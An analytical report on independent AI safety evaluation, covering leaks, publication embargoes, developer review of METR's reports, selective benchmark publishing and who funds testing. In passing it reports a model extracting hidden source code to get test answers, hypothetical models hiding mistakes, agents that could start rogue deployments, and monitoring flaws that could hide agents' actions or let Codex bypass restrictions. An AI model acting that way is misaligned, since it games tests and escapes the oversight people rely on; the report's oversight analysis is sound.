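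The model may also find the answers by itself, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden source code during METR's tests. A developer's promise can't prevent that, so evaluators should keep answers and scoring programs off any computer the model can reach.

Evaluators could avoid most of these problems by running the model on their own computers, but the developer would have to give them its weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Anthropic and the British institute have tried secure environments meant to protect both sides. Until these environments work on large commercial models, one side has to trust the other with secret information that it can't take back.

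### How often do evaluators leak?

The cases above can't establish how often outside access leads to leaks. They became public because a company announced a dismissal, prosecutors brought charges, or someone talked to a reporter. Leaks that went unnoticed or were settled privately would not be among them. OpenAI's supplier contracts make even their own terms confidential, so an evaluator that lost access after a breach might not be free to explain why. A developer that trained on an evaluator's questions would be even harder to catch.

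Most of the accusations here are against employees, but this doesn't show that employees are the greater danger, because there are far more of them than evaluators. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed July's letter on pacing AI development were 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading AI companies, which would put the total at roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations.

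If there were 15,000 employees and 300 evaluators, and each evaluator were ten times as likely to leak as each employee, evaluators would cause one leak in six. The chance that none of four known leaks came from an evaluator would then be nearly even. A short list of cases could therefore include no proven leak by an evaluator whether evaluators were much less careful than employees or more careful.

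The same figures also weaken the case for keeping evaluators out. Even if evaluators were ten times as likely to leak, a developer that excluded them all would still have five-sixths of its leaks. This assumes that every leak does equal damage, which may be wrong. An evaluator who works with several developers could take a secret directly to a competitor, although so could an employee who changes jobs.

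The evidence about embedded evaluators is even thinner, because the five arrangements of autumn 2026 had barely begun by December. If all five finish without a leak, that will be encouraging but not very informative. Even if 45 per cent of such arrangements led to a leak, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the five did. Developers and evaluators could learn more by publishing each year how many outsiders had access, for how long, and how many confirmed breaches each side committed. They could do that without revealing the secrets involved.

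## Who publishes first, and what is held back

An evaluator that protects all confidential information can still disagree with the developer about when to publish. Interest in a model peaks on launch day. A report published six weeks later has fewer readers, and many customers will already be using the model. But the developer wants launch day for its own announcement and system card.

### How each side can scoop the other

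The developer can more easily publish first, because it receives the evaluator's results while the contract still forbids the evaluator to publish them. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model hid its mistakes in 12 of 200 tasks, all of them among the longest. The developer could announce that outside tests found honest behaviour in 94 per cent of tasks. If the evaluator can't point out until a week later that the 12 were all long tasks, most journalists will already have written their stories.

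An evaluator could publish before the launch or hint on social media that it has seen something impressive. If several evaluators test the same model, one could publish early and take credit for a finding they all made.

An embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, can prevent all of this if it binds everyone. A non-disclosure agreement already works as an embargo on the evaluator, but the developer also needs to promise not to publish or paraphrase the evaluator's results before the same time. The parties also need to agree on a fallback date in case the launch is delayed. Otherwise, a developer that postpones a model indefinitely also postpones the report.

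The developer and the evaluator can also agree on how to credit the evaluator's work. The system card can name the evaluator and link to its full report, and the evaluator can check the developer's summary of its work before publication.

Testers can publish their reports on the day a model launches. METR did so for OpenAI's o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to the dates in its *Evaluation reports*. Its report on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model it tested without the company's involvement, came about six weeks after the release. Its report on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 also came about six weeks after release, even though Anthropic had cooperated, so a partnership doesn't guarantee a prompt report. The dates don't show whether METR and OpenAI had a formal embargo.

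### Two disputes over timing

There is no well-documented case of an evaluator breaking an embargo on a model, a developer publishing an evaluator's result after promising to wait, or one evaluator scooping another. All three remain risks, and confidential contracts could be hiding cases that have already happened. The nearest public examples are a dispute between two developers and a sponsor's control over when its role became public.

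AI companies' results on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, caused a quarrel in July 2025. The judges certified the results of several companies, including Google, and asked them to publish on 28 July, according to a Reuters report in GDN Online. OpenAI, which had not entered, ran its model on the same problems and announced a gold-medal score on 19 July. Google announced its result on 21 July. Both models had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points, but only Google's result was officially certified, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

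Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that his company had respected the Olympiad organisers' request to let experts verify the results and let the students enjoy their success first. OpenAI replied that a member of the Olympiad's board had given it permission to publish after Saturday's closing ceremony. If so, OpenAI broke no promise, but it still got the first headlines. The organisers let the cooperating companies publish on Monday, a week earlier than planned. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the change, since companies have little reason to observe an embargo that doesn't cover one of their competitors.

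The second case concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI wrote with funding from OpenAI. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 and received it before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI then reported that o3 had scored just over 25 per cent on the benchmark (Fortune, 2025).

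Epoch did not explain at that point that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. It did so only after one of its contractors complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing OpenAI was involved. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and disclosed that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Epoch accepted that its contract had never prevented it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

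The problem was the agreement itself, which neither side seems to have broken. It let the sponsor decide when readers could learn of a conflict of interest, and the sponsor gave permission only when it was about to announce a good score.

### What METR could publish about GPT-5 and later models

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 included a "note on independence" disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. The same condition applied to METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

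In an online discussion of the GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions were some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report METR gave OpenAI on 1 August (six days before the launch), and details of an "assurance checklist". He wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

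The checklist is the most important of these for readers because it contains statements about the model that METR relies on but can't check. METR published a summary of the checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In it, OpenAI gave assurances that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that the company had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

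METR forecast that, over the next six months, OpenAI's models would probably still fail at least half of the tasks that take a skilled person more than 20 hours. The summary's entry on this forecast records only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions. Readers can see that the forecast depends partly on something OpenAI told METR, but can't judge whether that information justifies the forecast.

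The restriction weakens as more information becomes public. METR (2026) explains in its note on GPT-5.6 Sol that it can freely publish any part of the evaluation that depends only on information that is now public. A developer that discloses little about a model therefore keeps more control over what its evaluators may publish.

METR got better terms for a broader exercise in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. None of the four companies had the right to approve the report. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

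The companies could still redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so several details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. METR also admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and to avoiding obvious comparisons between the companies. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced such judgements, so it might have kept the same claims about a company it didn't depend on.

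### The METR and Redwood pilot

The pilot at OpenAI that summer gave outsiders deeper access while providing less information to the public. CNA reported that the two researchers who examined the company's monitoring system could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. Besides the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions, they found one that might have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bypass security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions.

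The public summary of the evaluators' 61-page report appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. The evaluators could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had redacted any of it. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the two organisations said they had not meant the pilot to provide full public transparency about the system.

OpenAI had good reasons to keep most of the 61 pages private. Even after OpenAI had fixed a weakness, details of it could help attackers target any other companies that had built similar systems. The evaluators had also examined the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so some details would have been out of date by October.

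These reasons don't justify hiding the existence of redactions. Readers who learned that OpenAI had cut two passages for security reasons would be no closer to exploiting a vulnerability. OpenAI also accepted more openness elsewhere that summer. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the beginning of METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The evaluators could have made a similar statement about the monitoring pilot if their agreement had allowed it.

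Without one, readers don't know how many weaknesses the pilot found, or whether the summary leaves out the worst of them.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also select what the public sees by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor asks a question, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. The gap between two models' scores determines how often one should beat the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time, and one with an 11-point lead wins just under 52 per cent.

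*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers found that a few companies had tested many private versions at once and published scores only for the ones they chose. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard. Meta had 27 in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories, and inferred that only some providers knew they could test privately.

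Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck and the highest is usually a lucky one. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but give inconsistent figures for its size. Their summary of the findings puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20.

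They also tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The paper also argues that the biggest companies get more of the site's data, which they can use for training. Google received an estimated 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. In one experiment, raising the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site.

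The site's operator, now called Arena, disputes much of this. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also said the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. By its own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappeared as new votes came in. Arena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error, and that the training experiment used a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI, not votes from the site's visitors.

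Arena is right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies could easily be chance, since their margins of error were about 20 points either way. But with margins that wide, luck can also matter when a developer tests many versions. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, the best score among 27 identical models would on average be about 20 points too high. That is less than Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest and more than Arena's estimate, which assumes more votes. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions is harder to attribute to chance. One of them was probably better at pleasing Arena's voters, and Arena considers helping developers find such a version part of a good benchmark's purpose.

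Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, thought that Arena's initial response on social media avoided the main issue, which was that a company could still test dozens of versions, publish the best score and quietly withdraw the rest. This encourages developers to build models for the leaderboard and hides how well those models usually perform. That September, the operator, then called LMArena, published a policy that only partly addresses this problem (LMArena, 2025). Under the policy, the score of a model tested before release is marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which removes the benefit of luck. But developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately, so the public can't see how many attempts preceded a high score.

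Nobody has documented a developer doing the same with outside safety tests, but it would do more harm there. Suppose 30 per cent of models have a dangerous flaw, and an evaluator misses the flaw 40 per cent of the time but never raises a false alarm. One clean report lowers the chance that the model is flawed to about 15 per cent. But the developer could secretly hire three such evaluators, whose mistakes are independent, and publish a clean report if any of them writes one. At least one evaluator will miss a real flaw 78 per cent of the time, so the chance of a flaw after the published report is still about 25 per cent, even though the report could be honest and identical to the one from a single evaluator.

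### What to infer from a favourable report, and from silence

The following calculation uses hypothetical rates because nobody knows the real ones. The assumptions are deliberately harsher on developers than METR's account of its own reviews suggests.

Suppose outsiders test 1,000 models and find a serious problem in 300 of them. Whatever the result, one report in five misses launch day for an innocent reason, such as a staff shortage. That leaves 560 favourable and 240 unfavourable reports for the developers to review. They approve every favourable report. Of the unfavourable ones, they approve half (120) as written, approve another fifth (48) only after the evaluator removes the problem from the report, and block the rest (72).

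On launch day, readers see 608 reports that look favourable, and 48 of these omit a problem. A favourable report therefore lowers the chance of a problem from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent, so it is useful evidence even when the developer has a veto. If evaluators never agreed to cut a serious problem from a report, the chance would fall to zero, because this example assumes that the tests make no mistakes.

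Readers see no report on the other 272 models. The report was favourable but late for 140 of these, unfavourable and late for 60, and blocked by the developer for 72. The last two groups, 132 models or 49 per cent of the 272, have a problem. A reader who knows that a test took place but sees no report should therefore be considerably more worried than before, though a missing report doesn't prove a cover-up.

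The inference depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of a problem after a favourable report | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 8% | 49% |
| **No report is late for innocent reasons** | 8% | 100% |
| **Half of all reports are late for innocent reasons** | 8% | 36% |
| **Developers can't block or cut reports** | 0% | 30% |
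| **Readers don't know which models outsiders tested** | 8% | 32% |

If evaluators were never late, a developer must have blocked any missing report. When innocent delays are frequent, developers can more easily block reports unnoticed, because readers can't tell a blocked report from a late one. If developers had no veto, readers would learn nothing from a missing report, and the chance of a problem would stay at 30 per cent.

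The last row assumes that outsiders test one model in four, and that problems are equally common in tested and untested models. If evaluators keep the existence of their tests secret, readers can't separate the 272 tested models without a report from the 3,000 untested ones. Of these 3,272 models, 1,032 have a problem, or 32 per cent, barely above the starting figure. Blocking a report on a publicly known test invites suspicion, but a developer can block a report on a secret test with almost no suspicion, because it looks like any company that never invited evaluators in.

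Some agreements have allowed this kind of secrecy. OpenAI's supplier contracts make their own terms confidential. In METR's early 2026 exercise, companies could leave without any public notice at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. METR's report names four participants. If a fifth had joined, disliked METR's private findings and withdrawn, readers would not know. METR discloses this option, so readers do know that the companies in the report were all willing to stay. METR may have needed to offer it, because some companies might have refused to join if their withdrawal could become public.

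### What evaluators should disclose

The most useful thing an evaluator can disclose is that a test is taking place and the date by which it expects to report. If the developer objects that this reveals an unreleased model, the evaluator could announce only that it is working with the company, then identify the model at launch. For models the company never releases, the evaluator could publish how many evaluations it completed each year and how many it reported on.

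If the report is late, the evaluator should be free to tell readers whether it needs more time or the developer has asked it to wait. Even a one-sentence explanation would make it much harder for a developer to pass off a delay it requested as an innocent one.

The report should also specify what the evaluator tested. Kalkar and colleagues recommend recording the exact version and components of the system, its permitted uses, the safeguards the finding covers, and anything the evaluator left out and how that affects its conclusions. They would not automatically apply a finding to an updated model. Such details are easy to omit. In an online discussion of METR's GPT-5 report, Sato agreed with a reader that the report should have specified that METR tested the version called gpt-5-thinking, and noted that OpenAI's system card was clearer on this.

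Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. A strict limit would work badly for safety testing, because evaluators should examine as many checkpoints as is useful. But the developer could disclose how many versions outsiders tested and how many evaluators it hired, and each evaluator could confirm its own part. Readers could then tell whether a clean report was the only report or one of three.

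METR's summary statements about redactions are a good start, but they depend on METR's opinion of which cuts are important. An evaluator could also report the number of cuts and a broad reason for each, such as security or trade secrets, without revealing what it removed. It should also disclose whether the developer could approve the text or only comment on it, because readers have much less reason to trust a favourable conclusion if the developer had to approve it.

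When evaluators first publish a benchmark or result, they should disclose who paid and who could see the test questions, as Epoch has promised to do in future. They need to secure the right to disclose this before testing starts. Once an evaluator has done the work under a contract that forbids disclosure, it has to ask the developer for permission, and the developer will already know whether the results are good.

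## Free riding, and who pays for the testing

A good safety test is expensive to build, and most of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. Rivals can run it on their own models, governments can learn from the results, and the public is safer whether or not it contributed. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. Test suites fit this definition only partly, because their owners can refuse access and a suite becomes less useful once models have trained on it. But if a shared test prevents a disaster that would have turned the public against the whole industry, every developer benefits, including those that paid nothing.

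### Four developers and one test suite

Suppose four developers could share a suite of biology tests that costs $10 million to build. Each would gain $4 million from it through fewer accidents and less duplicated work. Together they would gain $16 million, more than the cost, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $6 million.

| Developers that pay | Cost to each payer | Net result for each payer | Gain for each non-payer |
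|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | $10 million | −$6 million | $4 million |
| **Two** | $5 million | −$1 million | $4 million |
| **Three** | $3.3 million | +$0.7 million | $4 million |
| **Four** | $2.5 million | +$1.5 million | n/a |

If all four developers share the bill, each comes out $1.5 million ahead. If one refuses to pay, it does even better, because the other three still make a small profit and so have a reason to build the suite without it. Each developer would therefore like to be the only one that refuses. But if two refuse, the remaining two would lose money by building the suite, so it doesn't get built.

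They could avoid this by each promising to pay only if the other three do. That might work for four companies that know each other well. It would be harder with twenty, or if a newcomer could use the suite without signing anything. One developer might also pay the whole bill in return for something its rivals don't get, such as a look at the questions.

Even if developers cooperated perfectly, they would leave out the benefit to the public. If each developer gained only $2 million and everyone else gained $12 million, the suite would be worth twice its cost, but the developers' combined gain of $8 million would not cover that cost. This is the best argument for public funding. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that governments fund test suites as they fund national measurement laboratories, with legal protection from the companies whose models they test. It also suggests that the experts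 who write the hardest questions may earn less than their work is worth to society.

### Free riding in practice

Developers rely on tests that other people fund. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplemented its own tests with outside ones, including METR's time-horizon evaluation and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI benefits from METR's work without paying for it, but it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for that, because METR refuses developers' money.

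Some non-profits charge developers to prevent this. FAR.AI, which researches AI safety, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges companies market rates where practical "to avoid subsidizing private actors". In *Funders*, Epoch AI gives much the same reason for charging at least as much as industry consultants do.

Governments also benefit from charities' work. The EvalEval Coalition, a 400-member group, designed a standard format for recording test results, which the American institute CAISI has adopted. Founders Pledge, which makes charitable grants, gave the coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard where policymakers can compare results. A common format is meant to be widely used, so nobody has behaved badly here, but someone has to keep paying to maintain it.

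Evaluators can also free-ride on one another. Reusing another group's test saves money and makes results comparable, but if everyone reuses the same tests, nobody pays to write new ones, and a flaw in an old test distorts everyone's results. An evaluator might put in less effort, too, because it knows another is testing the same model. Suppose an evaluator catches a certain fault 60 per cent of the time when it works hard and 40 per cent when it doesn't. If their mistakes are independent, two hard-working evaluators would together catch the fault 84 per cent of the time. Two that each left the hard work to the other would catch it 64 per cent of the time, barely more often than one hard-working evaluator alone. The developer could still truthfully report that two organisations had tested its model.

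There is no well-documented case of evaluators slacking in this way. Such a case would be hard to prove, since the only trace would be a fault that both evaluators missed.

There is also no well-documented case of a developer describing a light outside test as a full one. But a developer can easily give a milder version of that false impression by leaving out details. NPR reported that system cards can give little detail about how evaluators reached their results, so a reader may not be able to tell SecureBio's four days on Astra from a month's work. Leicht adds that developers choose which results to feature in their system cards. An evaluator's own report can correct the impression, but only for people who read both documents.

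### Who pays for the tests that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the widest survey of the evidence so far, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran or supplied it, and then to that organisation's funders. It covers 519 evaluations, an average of about seven per card. Of these, 68 per cent were internal, so only about two per card came from anyone else.

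The outside evaluations came from a few organisations that appear repeatedly on different developers' cards. Some of these organisations received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The funding came largely from a small set of charities, companies and governments, and it was more concentrated than it would have been if those funders had picked evaluators at random.

The mapping can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. If developers are more likely to hide their payments than charities are to hide their grants, the mapping will understate the developers' share. Counting evaluations also gives a short quiz the same weight as weeks of expert probing, and system cards contain only the tests that developers chose to cite. The 68 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how the work or the money is divided between insiders and outsiders, though it is a reasonable measure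 of what the public hears about.

Concentrated funding doesn't show that funders influence results. It may simply reflect how few donors care about the subject. It does make the field fragile, because one foundation could change its priorities and leave several evaluators short of money in the same year. Epoch AI is an extreme example. Its published list of donations of $70,000 or more includes about $47.8 million since June 2022 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. That is roughly 96 per cent of the donations on the list that have a stated amount. (The list excludes Epoch's income from contracts.)

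### What each source of money encourages

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, separate the question of who should pay for testing from the question of who should do it. AI companies gain most from advanced models, so there is a fair argument that they should pay for most of the testing. But this doesn't mean that they should do the testing or choose who does.

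| Source of money | What the evaluator has a reason to do | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Fees from the developer** | Keep the customer happy | The developer that benefits |
| **Free computing only** | Stay on good terms, to keep access and avoid a large bill | Mostly whoever pays the evaluator's staff |
| **Philanthropy** | Study the dangers that donors worry about | Donors |
| **Government** | Follow official priorities and avoid embarrassing ministers | Taxpayers |
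| **Pooled industry fund** | Satisfy the people who run the fund | All the developers that contribute |

Charging developers fees makes them pay for the testing, as they should, but it also creates the worst conflict of interest. Making payment independent of the result helps only a little, because an evaluator whose results disappoint the developer could still lose the next contract.

Free computing also gives a developer influence over an evaluator, because running a large model through thousands of long tasks is expensive and the developer can stop providing the computing, just as it can stop inviting the evaluator. A rule on access could weaken this pressure, since evaluators have less reason to feel grateful for access that a developer is expected to give. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators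 free access, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Donors have no model to sell, so an evaluator that depends on them can risk annoying a developer. But donors have opinions about which risks are important, and an evaluator that wants its next grant may neglect a duller problem that affects more people today, such as mistakes in benefit claims.

Future donations for testing may also depend on the value of AI companies. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The estimate assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, and it is based on some $370 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation and by Anthropic's founders and employees. TNW argues that a fall in AI share prices would then shrink the budget for checking AI companies just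 when they needed more checking. This concern applies more to future donations than to current ones, since most of what Coefficient has given away came from a Facebook fortune.

Governments can offer evaluators security clearances and legal powers. Thurnherr and colleagues think public institutes are best suited to tests that need classified information or a high degree of independence, though these institutes are costly and do little to help private evaluators grow. Berger told Semafor that the American and British institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

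How governments and donors pay for testing also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines evaluation in Africa, argues that grants for single projects can produce good tests but can't keep a team together to follow a model through its updates. It found no organisation documented as having all three of a permanent team, a mandate of several years and its own computing power to assess systems used in African settings. Kenya's AI safety institute has the first two. A new version of a model can make last year's results obsolete, so a grant that ends with the first report can leave the funder without current results.

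### What the main evaluators accept

Evaluators have reached quite different conclusions about which money is safe to take.

METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR out of a $38 million philanthropic award. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has said it needs so much partly because it has to compete with developers on pay to hire people who can judge their increasingly complicated safety arguments. The salaries developers offer therefore affect the cost of testing their models.

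Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite view of fees and asks developers to pay fair market value, at least until the field has a better arrangement. AVERI is a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies. When asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for one audit, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation.

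| | Money from developers | Other funding |
|---|---|---|
| **METR** | None, though it uses large amounts of free computing; no donations from frontier AI companies' employees | Donations, including about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026; a small contract with the European AI Office |
| **Apollo Research** | Market-rate fees that never depend on the result; no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates | $2.2 million from Open Philanthropy in an early grant; private investors since 2026 |
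| **Epoch AI** | Fees at or above consultants' rates, with editorial independence over publishable work | $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone |
| **FAR.AI** | Market rates where practical, up to 10 per cent of its total revenue | Philanthropy |
| **Redwood Research** | n/a | $36.6 million from Coefficient, awarded in November 2025 |
| **AVERI** | No cash; free use of models | n/a |

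Transluce, which also raises donations, took no fee for its November pilot at OpenAI.

FAR.AI's cap is the simplest protection in the table. Under it, an organisation with annual revenue of $20 million could earn at most $2 million from all developers combined, so losing an angry customer would hurt but not threaten its survival. The cap does less to protect the public's access to findings. FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish non-confidential insights, but it still signs non-disclosure agreements that often prevent it from commenting on unreleased models.

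In January 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because it expected demand to outgrow what a non-profit could meet. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it had raised money from investors and would sell tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with companies at the frontier of building or using them. Some of those companies could be developers whose models it tests. Apollo would then have a reason to keep those developers happy as software customers, and also a reason to publicise dangers that its software addresses.

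Apollo has kept the product team separate from research and reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has criticized the terms that developers impose on evaluators. These steps are sensible, but the conflict-of-interest norms Apollo published two months earlier covered grants and investments and did not mention product sales. Apollo should now publish what it earns from each developer it evaluates.

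Epoch has an unusual policy of investing part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, so that it has more money if AI booms and its work becomes more important. This makes sense for a charity planning its budget, but it is more awkward for an organisation that investors consult about the pace of AI progress. Reformers have proposed equity bans that would prevent auditors from directly holding such shares in the companies they audit.

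### The price of a sponsor

FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded, illustrates what happens when one company pays for a test that everyone can use. Epoch AI approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which also supplied some technical expertise. (Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot.)

Epoch kept the right to test any company's models on the 300 problems and publish the results, so OpenAI's competitors could benefit from a benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. In return for its funding, OpenAI owned the problems, saw most of the solutions, and could stop Epoch from sharing them with anyone else. These privileges may have justified the expense, but they also made OpenAI's own scores harder to trust.

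These terms became public only after OpenAI had announced o3's score. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing as bruce, then asked what the terms meant for the score and why Epoch had settled for a verbal promise that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the promise.

Epoch's main technical remedy was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch was still finalising this set when it published its explanation, so it could not have used the set to check the original o3 result. The protection is also limited, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, and the set is small enough that chance could hide a modest advantage. If a model solves about a quarter of all the problems, chance would typically produce a gap of nearly 7 percentage points between its score on these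 50 and its score on the other 250. Only a gap of about 13 points or more would be good evidence that seeing the solutions had helped.

Epoch also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part. Its list of funders and clients now includes two further FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026: an audit of the data, and a program for checking answers to a newer collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Google DeepMind paid for an evaluation on FrontierMath the same year, and the charity Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot of the newer collection. Having more funders should make Epoch less dependent on any one sponsor. But its promises still allow a sponsor to own a test and see the answers, as long as Epoch discloses this. That may be good enough for a mathematics contest, but a developer shouldn't have the answers to a test of whether a model would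 deceive it.

### Paying without choosing

A pooled fund would let developers pay for tests without buying such privileges. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) model their fund on early boiler inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations that now inspect German cars. Koivula and Tlaie would have each leading AI company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million.

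The fund would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum would help start it. Assessors would have to qualify for the work and move to a different company after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes somewhat further, proposing to combine funding with accreditation in one independent body.

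A voluntary fund has the same free-rider problem as the shared test suite. A developer that stays out saves $10 million or more and still benefits if the fund's work prevents a disaster. Brewers had a better reason to join their association, because an inspection protected the owner's own boiler. A company that trains a dangerous model may not be the one that suffers most from it. Kalkar and colleagues avoid this problem by making payment compulsory, which requires a law. Without one, the best hope is probably a conditional agreement in which each company owes its contribution only once all the others have signed.

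The formula would also favour developers that rent their computers over those that build their own data centres. Renting involves less capital spending, so a developer that rents could train an equally powerful model and pay much less. A levy on total spending on computing would be fairer. The sums are also modest for an industry this size. Four companies at the bottom of the range would contribute a total of about $40 million a year, little more than half of what METR alone raised in commitments in six months.

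Brundage favours something similar. On X, he suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", and said he was most confident that any explicit policy would be better than drifting into dependence on developers' money. The rule addresses the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their testers, and there is good experimental evidence for it from a very different industry.

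### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Separate teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

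Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked in both groups and became more truthful only where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from more honest auditors.

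The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ from one another. Most of this modest average reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator knew how much they really polluted.

AI developers also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. The experiment shows that this arrangement can corrupt a whole market of qualified professionals, and that changing it can make the same people honest quite quickly.

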